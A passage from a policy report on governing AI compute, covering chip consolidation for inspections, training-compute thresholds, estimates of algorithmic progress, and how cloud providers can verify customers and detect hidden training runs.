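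Scher and colleagues see consolidation as the only feasible way to monitor existing chips, short of destroying them, because the chips' built-in security is too weak for remote monitoring. They think developing good enough security would take two to five years, and producing new chips or refitting old ones would take more time. After that, the chips might not need to be in one place.

### Shared premises, separate owners

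Owners can keep ownership of their chips under this plan because inspectors only need access to the hardware. A small owner whose chips moved to a large data center would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this much of a burden because cloud customers already work that way.

Letting owners keep their chips should also make the plan cheaper and less unpopular. Scher and colleagues mention one possible legal basis in the United States, the government's power to take private property for public use, which requires it to pay compensation. Compensating owners for a move and some lost time would presumably cost less than buying their chips.

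A year before the draft agreement, Scher and Thiergart suggested that governments start with persuasion, offering tax incentives or help with infrastructure to universities, start-ups and other owners of small numbers of chips if they put them in large data centers. Alternatively, a government could build computing facilities that such users can rent cheaply, so they don't need their own chips. Neither measure needs an international agreement, and both could begin while governments are still debating whether stricter measures are necessary. Scher and Thiergart say that verification depends mainly on where the chips are, and much less on who owns or uses them.

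Consolidation therefore requires housing chips in shared data centers, but small buyers could still buy and own them. If sellers had to deliver every chip to a registered data center, inspectors would have the same ten or sixty buildings to visit as they would if every user rented.

Barnett still has a point in wanting to limit the sales themselves. Once thousands of small owners have the chips, collecting them again is slow and may not fully succeed, and voluntary incentives will appeal least to the owners with something to hide. A limit on sales prevents the chips from spreading. Incentives alone would not, but a delivery condition would, as long as the data center needed official approval before releasing the chips.

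### What consolidation can't reach

Concealment is the most serious problem. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government actively tries to hide a site, nobody can rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger site would be difficult to keep secret. It estimates that about a million chips would still have no known owner after thorough tracing, and it treats that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even a perfect register of the other chips would not help find such a cluster.

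In the 1980s the IAEA made the mistake of concentrating on the nuclear facilities that countries had declared. Avellar and Grunewald cite this as one reason it missed Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities, declared or not. For AI chips, that would mean combining inspections with sales data, intelligence and tips from insiders. Inspectors might also need to compare a data center's floor plan with the finished building, because a large site can have a hidden room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends borrowing this check from the IAEA.

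Military sites are especially hard to track because the governments that run them consider their secrecy legitimate. Barnett expects that states may refuse to include chips in sensitive military data centers, and that some may stockpile chips if they expect restrictions. These sites may not appear in electricity records either. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, enough in many cases for tens of thousands of chips. They advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. For existing sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. This is probably realistic, but it leaves rivals less certain about the places they worry about most.

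Cost is another objection. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Consolidation reduces the number of visits, but moving the chips also costs money. Gathering the small owners' million chips in the illustration above would take about 1,000 MW of data center capacity, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might have to build more capacity before they could finish.

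Concentrating chips also makes it easier to use them for one enormous training run. Ten clusters of 100,000 chips are much better suited to this than ten thousand groups of 100. A government that broke an agreement and took over the sites could start such a run quickly. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this risk by allowing chips to exist at all. They count on inspectors to notice a violation and on other countries to be willing to act, and they note that a few known sites are also easier to shut down.

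Some states won't let inspectors in. There is some precedent for persuading them, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few holdouts. But if the holdouts had enough chips for a large training run, other governments would have little reason to accept limits on their own chips, however carefully they had counted them.

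## How small a group of chips must be tracked?

Whether consolidation is feasible depends on the smallest cluster that governments need to worry about. If that is 10,000 H100s, they have at most about 1,300 large data centers to look at. If it is 100 H100s, they have 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of at least that size to look at, according to an estimate cited in *How to Catch a GPU*.

The limit also determines who Barnett's restriction on small buyers would affect. Servers commonly hold eight H100s, so a university laboratory with three such servers would exceed a limit of 16 chips. With a limit of 10,000, nearly every university and start-up could keep its own machines.

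Some parts of a tracking system still work well as the minimum cluster size to be tracked falls, though they cost more. Officials can still follow each new chip from the factory and monitor each chip in a registered building. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden clusters fails first.

### How much training a group of chips can do

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

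training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that the program achieves. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, calls estimating computation from utilization the hardware-based method. The alternative is to estimate it from the size of the model.

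An H100 is rated at 989 trillion (about 10¹⁵) operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilization, it does about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

| H100s | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| 750 | 10²⁵ | 39 days |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 7 hours |

Together, the 750 chips in the second row are close to a US legal limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules).

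The table is only a rough guide. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a developer who wants to finish training in a month instead of a year needs twelve times as many chips.

### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

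When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, 10²⁴ operations was slightly below what developers were using to train models near the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. The researchers chose a number below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, partly to leave a buffer for better algorithms. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

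The lower limit of 10²² is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far appeared harmless. Watching the runs between the two limits would also help inspectors notice if algorithms were improving despite the agreement.

Models that already exist need a different rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the draft instead prohibits training these models further with more than 10²³ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with some extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore typically still be allowed.

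The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the training limits. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic but realistic, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. With the table's slower assumptions, they take 18 days and five years, respectively. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore do training that requires approval, but would need years to do training that the agreement prohibits.

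Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that few individuals would ever reach and that governments had some chance of enforcing. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so they are not confident that a limit of 16 can be enforced, and they say it might have to come down to 8.

Other proposals are much less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the numbers in several of them. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would both prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit. They would require licenses for clusters starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second respectively, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Spreading training over several sites would weaken any of these limits on cluster size.

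### How better algorithms shrink the cluster

Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given level of capability takes less compute over time, because training methods and data improve. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a task that takes *N* chips today takes *N*/*g*ᵗ chips after *t* years. With a threefold gain each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips now needs about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. By then, a task that once required a building with a row of cooling towers could run in something like a shipping container.

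Better algorithms weaken the 16-chip limit. On the table's assumptions, 16 H100s can do a fifth of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. After about 18 months of algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, an unmonitored cluster of that size could produce in a year a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. If Scher and colleagues are right about where the danger starts, such a model shouldn't be dangerous, but their safety margin would be shrinking and they have little room to lower the limit further. They therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

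The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Other estimates vary widely. Ho's later survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, gets 16-fold or 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averages the results. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

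| Gain per year | Source | Chips for a 10,000-chip task after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 3,900 | 1,500 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 1,100 | 120 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 100 | 1 |
| 60× | MIRI | 3 | Less than 1 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast, and MIRI itself expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200. But even the tenfold row would be a serious problem for anyone relying on a size limit.

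The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, while MIRI also includes the later stages. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains.

The methods also have serious weaknesses. MIRI takes a level of capability, finds the models that each reached it with less compute than any before, and draws a line through them. There are often only a few such models, and Epoch AI notes that lines like these occasionally give absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models can use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho's assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the estimated rate as much as nine times too high. Estimates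 can also vary widely within a single dataset. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that, with training compute held fixed, models improved by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale.

MIRI measures catch-up progress, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to match a capability level that another has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for deciding which clusters to track, because a hidden project would probably try to copy something that already exists.

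*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) should give supporters of size limits some hope. The researchers tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Combined with estimates from other research, the measured gains came to less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest seems to have come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If so, much of the yearly gain came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, and a cap on the size of training runs would slow further gains.

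That conclusion needs better evidence. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for 10²³ FLOP are an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an equally big improvement on some benchmarks. Governments would have little time to lower a limit after such a jump.

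AI systems that do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, but the result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress kept accelerating, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. So if the high estimates of algorithmic progress are right, progress may soon be even faster than they suggest.

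All of this applies to a fixed level of capability, which is what Barnett and Scher and colleagues care about. For export controls, the smallest cluster that matters is growing. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a rival needs more and more chips to keep up with the frontier. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead can ignore a cluster of 100 chips, at least for training.

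### Running a finished model

A finished model needs few chips to run because answering a question takes far less arithmetic than training does. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

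Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization. Generating a 1,000-token answer with that model would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second on one H100 at the same utilization.

Memory often determines how many chips are needed to run a model, because the whole model has to fit. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so one of these models could fit on it. Companies with millions of users need many more chips because they answer so many questions at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold.

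This is why Barnett thinks governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. The term includes models that could do enough AI research to build a more dangerous successor, so the deadline might come well before a model could do great harm by itself. Once such a model had been trained, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run it. They would also have to check what those chips were doing, either by looking for forbidden work or by allowing only approved models.

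Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and a terabyte of data is easy to copy. Barnett thinks that if the weights became public, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using them.

Large clusters would still matter, because someone with 16 chips can run a dangerous model but can't run thousands of copies of it to do research. Some models also become more capable when they run for longer. Barnett argues that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of compute, it may only be possible on clusters that governments already monitor. Consolidation could therefore limit how much people do with a dangerous model even when it can't stop them from getting it.

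### Are compute limits worth having?

Some governments have based rules on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount 750 H100s can perform in about a year. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule covers the compute used to run a model.

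Ansari considers that a serious gap. Developers can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools and memory, and they can compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more compute when it ran. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but extra compute at run time can replace some training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a broader objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

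Fixed numbers also go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Raising the threshold would keep the list of models short. But because of algorithmic progress, a model just below the new threshold could be much more capable than a model just below the old one was in 2023.

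Defenders of compute limits mostly accept these points but reply that a limit is useful as a first screen. Regulators can estimate training compute before a run begins, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, propose a way to define and update the EU's threshold. Ansari also wants to keep thresholds but argues that they aren't enough without rules for how people run models.

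Rules on the use of models aren't ready to replace limits on training. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting that use and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. So a government that fears a rival's secret project still has good reason to limit training, even if the limit catches less every year.

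## What can a cloud provider see and stop that a chip seller cannot?

A company that sells chips learns about the buyer before delivery but may learn nothing afterwards, while a company that rents them out deals with the customer for as long as the rental lasts. Heim and Egan based their December 2023 advice to BIS on this difference and compared selling with renting on four kinds of control.

| Control over | Selling chips | Renting out chips |
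|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only, not resale | Yes, given good enough checks on customers |
| User | Only at the point of sale | Possible throughout the rental |
| Use | None | Possible, from the amount of computing |
| Later changes | None | High |

Export rules can bar a shipment to a country, but the first buyer can resell the chips there. A cloud provider can keep refusing customers from that country for as long as it runs the chips. It can also check a customer again if the company changes hands or wants more capacity, whereas a seller can check a buyer only before the sale. The provider can tell from billing roughly how large a customer's project is, and it can cut the customer off if a government decides that some activity has become too dangerous. Renting also prevents customers from stockpiling computing power, whereas a buyer can combine several small chip shipments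 into one large cluster.

The column on selling was fair in 2023 but now understates what a chip seller can see and stop. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that neoclouds now have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. As a condition of new deals, Nvidia also wants foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, which cites *Financial Times* reporting. Some chip sellers have gone further and warned neoclouds that they could lose their supply if they rent even part of their capacity to Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms*.

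Sellers now have some influence over who uses their chips, but they can only threaten to withhold future shipments. That threat matters less to a neocloud that already has enough chips, and carrying it out doesn't stop the neocloud from using the chips it has.

The renting column describes what providers could do, not necessarily what they do. Each "possible" holds only if the provider collects the information, checks it and acts on it.

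### Four roles for providers

In 2024, Heim and colleagues described four roles that providers would have to fill: securing systems, keeping records, verifying claims and enforcing rules. They also judged how feasible each role was with the technology of the time.

Securing means protecting the customer's model and data from theft, with guards and locks at the building, up-to-date software and firewalls. Heim and colleagues thought that security-conscious providers could stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state. Smaller providers may not stop even the opportunistic attackers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI clouds, titled its August 2026 findings *most neoclouds suck at security*. It looks for out-of-date software with known weaknesses and interviews customers.

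Record keeping is the easiest of the four, because providers already store most of the information for billing. If someone used a model to cause harm, investigators could trace who had rented the chips that trained it. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty, so a provider might keep its records private unless it suspected a violation or received a legal demand.

Verifying takes more effort. The provider checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their work matches what they declared. For example, if a developer said it had used its chips to train several small models, none large enough to need approval, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim.

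Providers enforce rules by limiting or ending access. They already close accounts routinely, but blocking a particular model is much harder because they normally can't tell which model a customer is running.

Like a cloud provider, a chip seller can check a buyer's identity and keep a record of the sale, but it cannot verify later activity or withdraw access.

### One customer, from application to suspension

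Suppose a fictional company, Northgate, asks to rent 16,000 H100s for a year to run a translation service. Suppose also that providers must identify every customer whose use reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Heim and Egan supported in 2023.

Northgate has to negotiate with the provider rather than order the chips on a website, as was usual in 2023 for rentals of more than 512 chips. During negotiations, the provider collects the company's legal name, registration number and address, and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It checks these against US government lists of restricted companies and people. It then compares the declared use with Northgate's public accounts to see whether a translation business of that size could need 16,000 chips.

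These checks catch careless applicants more reliably than careful ones. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough identity checks as moderately effective. They rate comparing purchases with the customer's line of business as weak, since a front company can choose a business that explains its purchases. Fist pointed out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* in early 2024 that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for shell companies and false papers. Northgate passes the checks and begins renting.

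The provider adds up Northgate's chip-hours and converts them to FLOP with the formula from the previous section. At 40% utilization, 16,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP on day 183. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on days 91 and 146. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold before passing the identity check.

The dates depend on the assumed utilization. If Northgate's engineers achieve 60%, the company crosses the threshold on day 122, two months before the provider's estimate. The provider could assume 100% to be safe, which would move its estimate up to day 73, but it would then also flag customers who are far below the threshold.

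At the first warning, the provider asks what the chips are doing, and Northgate repeats that they are translating. The provider's network records don't fit that answer, because Northgate's traffic looks like training. Heim and Egan explain that a service with many users sends them a steady stream of data, often with a lull at night, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data with one another and sends little outside the cluster.

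The provider reports the mismatch to the government. (A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 set a 15-day deadline for reporting large training runs by foreign customers.) There may be an innocent explanation, such as a new version of the translation model, so officials ask for one. If they aren't satisfied, the provider can reduce the number of chips, pause the job or close the account. If Northgate had bought the chips, officials would have needed to find them and get into the building.

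Suspension stops the training, but it doesn't retrieve anything Northgate has already downloaded. If the company copied a partly trained model on day 90, it can resume training it elsewhere.

A threshold this high affects very few customers. Heim and Egan estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $350 million at 2023 rental prices. They contrast this with banking, where identity checks apply to every customer and cost financial companies in the United States and Canada about $57 billion in 2022. But if better algorithms force governments to lower the threshold, the burden grows. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $3.5 million at the same prices, an amount thousands of companies could afford.

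### What providers know without reading the code

Northgate's provider got most of the information it used from the ordinary running of its business. This table, adapted from Heim and colleagues, separates information that providers usually have from information they would get only by inspecting a customer's work.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
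| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and model settings | Not normally | Depends on the inspection |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, but they give only an upper limit on what a customer did. A bill for 10²⁶ FLOP could cover training one very large model, training a hundred models at 10²⁴ FLOP each, or running a popular chatbot with no training. Readings of power and network traffic help distinguish these cases. The provider would have to look at the code and data to learn what a model is for, or whether its training data included the genomes of viruses.

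Providers promise not to inspect customers' work without permission, except to keep their systems running or when the law compels them. Some also sell "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the provider can't read it. Customers have good reason to want this privacy, because a frontier model is among its developer's most valuable secrets and, as Fist notes, the provider is often a direct competitor. A French AI laboratory may not want an American cloud company recording what it trains.

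Heim and colleagues therefore reject general inspection of customers' code. They prefer to use the same encryption technology to let customers prove specific facts about their work. A sealed part of the chip could issue a signed statement that a training run used a certain amount of compute, or that a safety test had a certain result, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this method for real workloads.

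Even basic identity checks raise legal problems across borders. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, and American providers that collect information on European customers for the US government could face similar challenges. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, whereas European privacy law mainly protects individuals. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), however, cites an objection that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that providers could lawfully and profitably monitor the content of customers' work at the scale required, even with privacy-protecting technology.

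### Recognizing training from the outside

Provider oversight would be much easier to accept if a provider could recognize training without looking at code. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that software could sort workloads accurately when customers cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their workloads. Two studies have since tested this.

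Both rely on a physical difference between training a model and running it. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much arithmetic, because the chip also calculates how each weight should change. It then updates the weights, which leaves a recognizable pattern in its power use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to identify training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference, and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector. When someone who had studied how the detector worked designed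 new disguises, it caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised runs. Once it had been given examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it.

Training spread over several chips was easier to recognize, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, because the traffic between the chips revealed it. That is encouraging, since the runs that worry governments use thousands of chips. But the largest machines in the experiments had only eight chips, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a frontier-sized cluster.

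False alarms are a more immediate problem. The detector mistook about 3% of other work for training. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs running and ten of them are hidden training. The detector would flag those ten and about 300 others. If the provider first used billing records to narrow the search to the 100 largest jobs, it would have about three false alarms to investigate. So the detector works best as a second step, after the provider has filtered jobs by size.

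The study also supports the general case for renting over selling, because the readings are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the machine. A renter usually controls its own programs but not the system underneath, so the provider can take the readings itself. An owner controls the whole machine and could replace the readings with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring an owner would require chips that make the readings hard to tamper with and sign them so that nobody could swap them on the way to the regulator.

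A measuring device outside the chip would avoid that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From the current alone, their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model. The software at first caught the best disguise 48% to 88% of the time, then at least 98% of the time once it had a rule for detecting traces of weight updates. The researchers tested only one chip, and a regulator using such probes would need access to the building. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third option, measurements of timing and memory that might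 remain informative even if neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted.

All of this helps only with rules about training. Ansari points out that identity checks suit training because it involves a few large customers with long jobs, while finished models receive huge numbers of small, often automated requests. A provider may know which company runs a model on its chips but nothing about the people using the model. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take unusually large amounts of compute, so a provider might not spot them by volume.

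### Resellers and split workloads

A provider's direct customer may not be the user. TechRadar's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI* describes a 2024 investigation that found Chinese organizations using Amazon's cloud through local intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for example, paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for access to servers with Nvidia chips that it couldn't legally have imported. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and export rules at the time did not prohibit such rentals.

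A high threshold would miss a case like this one. At $5 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 5,600 hours on an H100, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than one ten-thousandth of 10²⁶, so Heim and Egan's proposed scheme would not have required an identity check. To catch many small rentals, they also wanted providers to tell the government every six months how much computing power each region was renting, so that officials could notice a sudden rise even if no single customer stood out. But these regional totals are accurate only if providers know where their customers are, and an intermediary may hide that.

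The rule proposed in 2024 would have required American providers to make their foreign resellers run the same identity checks. But those resellers would be checking customers they depend on for income. Unlike a chip seller, a provider that discovers a reseller breaking the rules can cut off the reseller's whole account, though its honest customers would lose access too.

Customers can also divide their work among providers so that none of them sees the full amount. Banks call this structuring when criminals break up large deposits to avoid being reported. Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult for frontier developers. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to split the work among about ten providers to stay below the threshold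 at each. Few providers have enough capacity to rent out a share that large.

This argument applies only to developers who need far more computing power than the threshold. Someone who needs slightly more could stay under it by splitting the work between two providers. The threshold also falls behind the frontier unless governments keep raising it.

Slow connections between sites don't rule out splitting a training run across them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated a well-funded developer training one model on many clusters, each too small to require reporting. It suggests that the developer could exceed most regulatory compute thresholds within two years, even with only 16 H100-equivalents per cluster and household-grade internet connections. The scenario involves unreported hardware, whereas a cloud provider would at least have billing records for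 the chips it rents out. But it undermines the assumption that a large training run must happen in one building.

The obvious remedy is for providers to compare customer records, since each has records only on its own customers. None has records on chips that customers own. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. A provider with a customer close to the threshold could then learn whether the same customer was renting heavily elsewhere. American banks already share some information on suspected money laundering under a federal program, and Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for cloud providers. Competition law complicates this by restricting what rivals may tell each other about their customers. The comparison would also miss a customer that used a different company name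 with each provider.

### Leases of whole buildings

Billing records are least informative for some of the largest customers. When a customer rents chips by the hour, the bill shows when the chips were in use. But a customer that leases an entire data center for several years pays for the capacity whether it uses the chips to train models, to answer questions or not at all.

For example, Anthropic has leased Colossus 1, which has 300,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, those chips could reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in about ten days. The provider would learn nothing from seeing Anthropic pass it that it didn't know when it signed the lease. To find out more, the provider would need technical readings or the customer's own account of its work.

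Large customers may also rent "bare metal", meaning machines without the provider's software on them. The provider still controls the network and the power supply but can see little of what happens inside the machines. Any readings that the customer's software passes along are also easier to falsify. Bare-metal rental is therefore closer to a sale, at least for overseeing how the chips are used, though the provider can still switch them off.

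Colocation landlords have even less information, but they do have contracts. A law firm's advisory from October 2026, Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, warns landlords that hosting AI servers exposes them to export control risks and recommends addressing these in contract terms. For example, a lease could require the tenant to name its customers and let the landlord cut the power if the tenant refuses.

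### How well do providers check customers now?

There is little public evidence on how often providers detect a false identity or notice a customer dividing its work, and nobody seems to have published a systematic test. The available evidence is mostly individual cases, which are ambiguous. In the rentals by INF Tech and Tencent described earlier, a better identity check would only have confirmed who the customer was, because identity checks stop a rental only if a rule prohibits that customer from having it.

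Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that mandatory checks would close the gap that has let Chinese organizations use restricted chips undetected. This claim is plausible for customers who hide behind intermediaries, but less so for those who sign contracts in their own names. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that information on Chinese use of data centers inside the United States is especially scarce. It suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily domestically.

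If that is right, the possibility of being watched already influences where customers go. This is a point in favor of oversight, because it suggests that customers take the risk of detection seriously. But it also supports a warning from Heim and Egan, who expected strict rules in one country to send customers to providers elsewhere. They wanted the United States to agree on common checks with other countries that have many data centers, such as Japan, Singapore and the members of the EU.

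Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors, approved by BIS, review chip exporters' identity checks. They also want cloud providers to report twice a year how much compute each large customer used, supported by billing records. They rate both measures as moderately effective. A weakness of the exporter audits is that they rely on companies to flag the customers who need checking, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason not to.

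### When the provider is its own customer

Northgate's provider had no stake in the translation business and lost only a customer when it reported what it had found. The largest owners of AI chips do have a stake in the work they would report on. Google provides cloud services and also trains its own frontier models, so its staff would have to report their own employer's suspicious training runs. Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from them. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for false reporting in these cases, because provider and developer both profit from faster progress.

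Proposals include whistleblower protection, direct inspections by the regulator and, in the longer term, operating licenses that require some independence between a provider and the AI developers it serves. A government could also use competition law to limit the closest partnerships between providers and developers. These measures resemble bank supervision more than customer checks, and they require more government staff than a scheme that leaves most of the work to providers.

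This is a serious gap in overseeing AI through the cloud, because three of the five leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, belong to companies with large data centers of their own. The readings Rahman and Tajdari used would come from machines the developer's company controls. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's would not depend on the company's honesty in the same way, but a regulator would have to install it and would probably need someone on site to guard it.

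## What happens to chips after they are sold, and can location tracking follow them?

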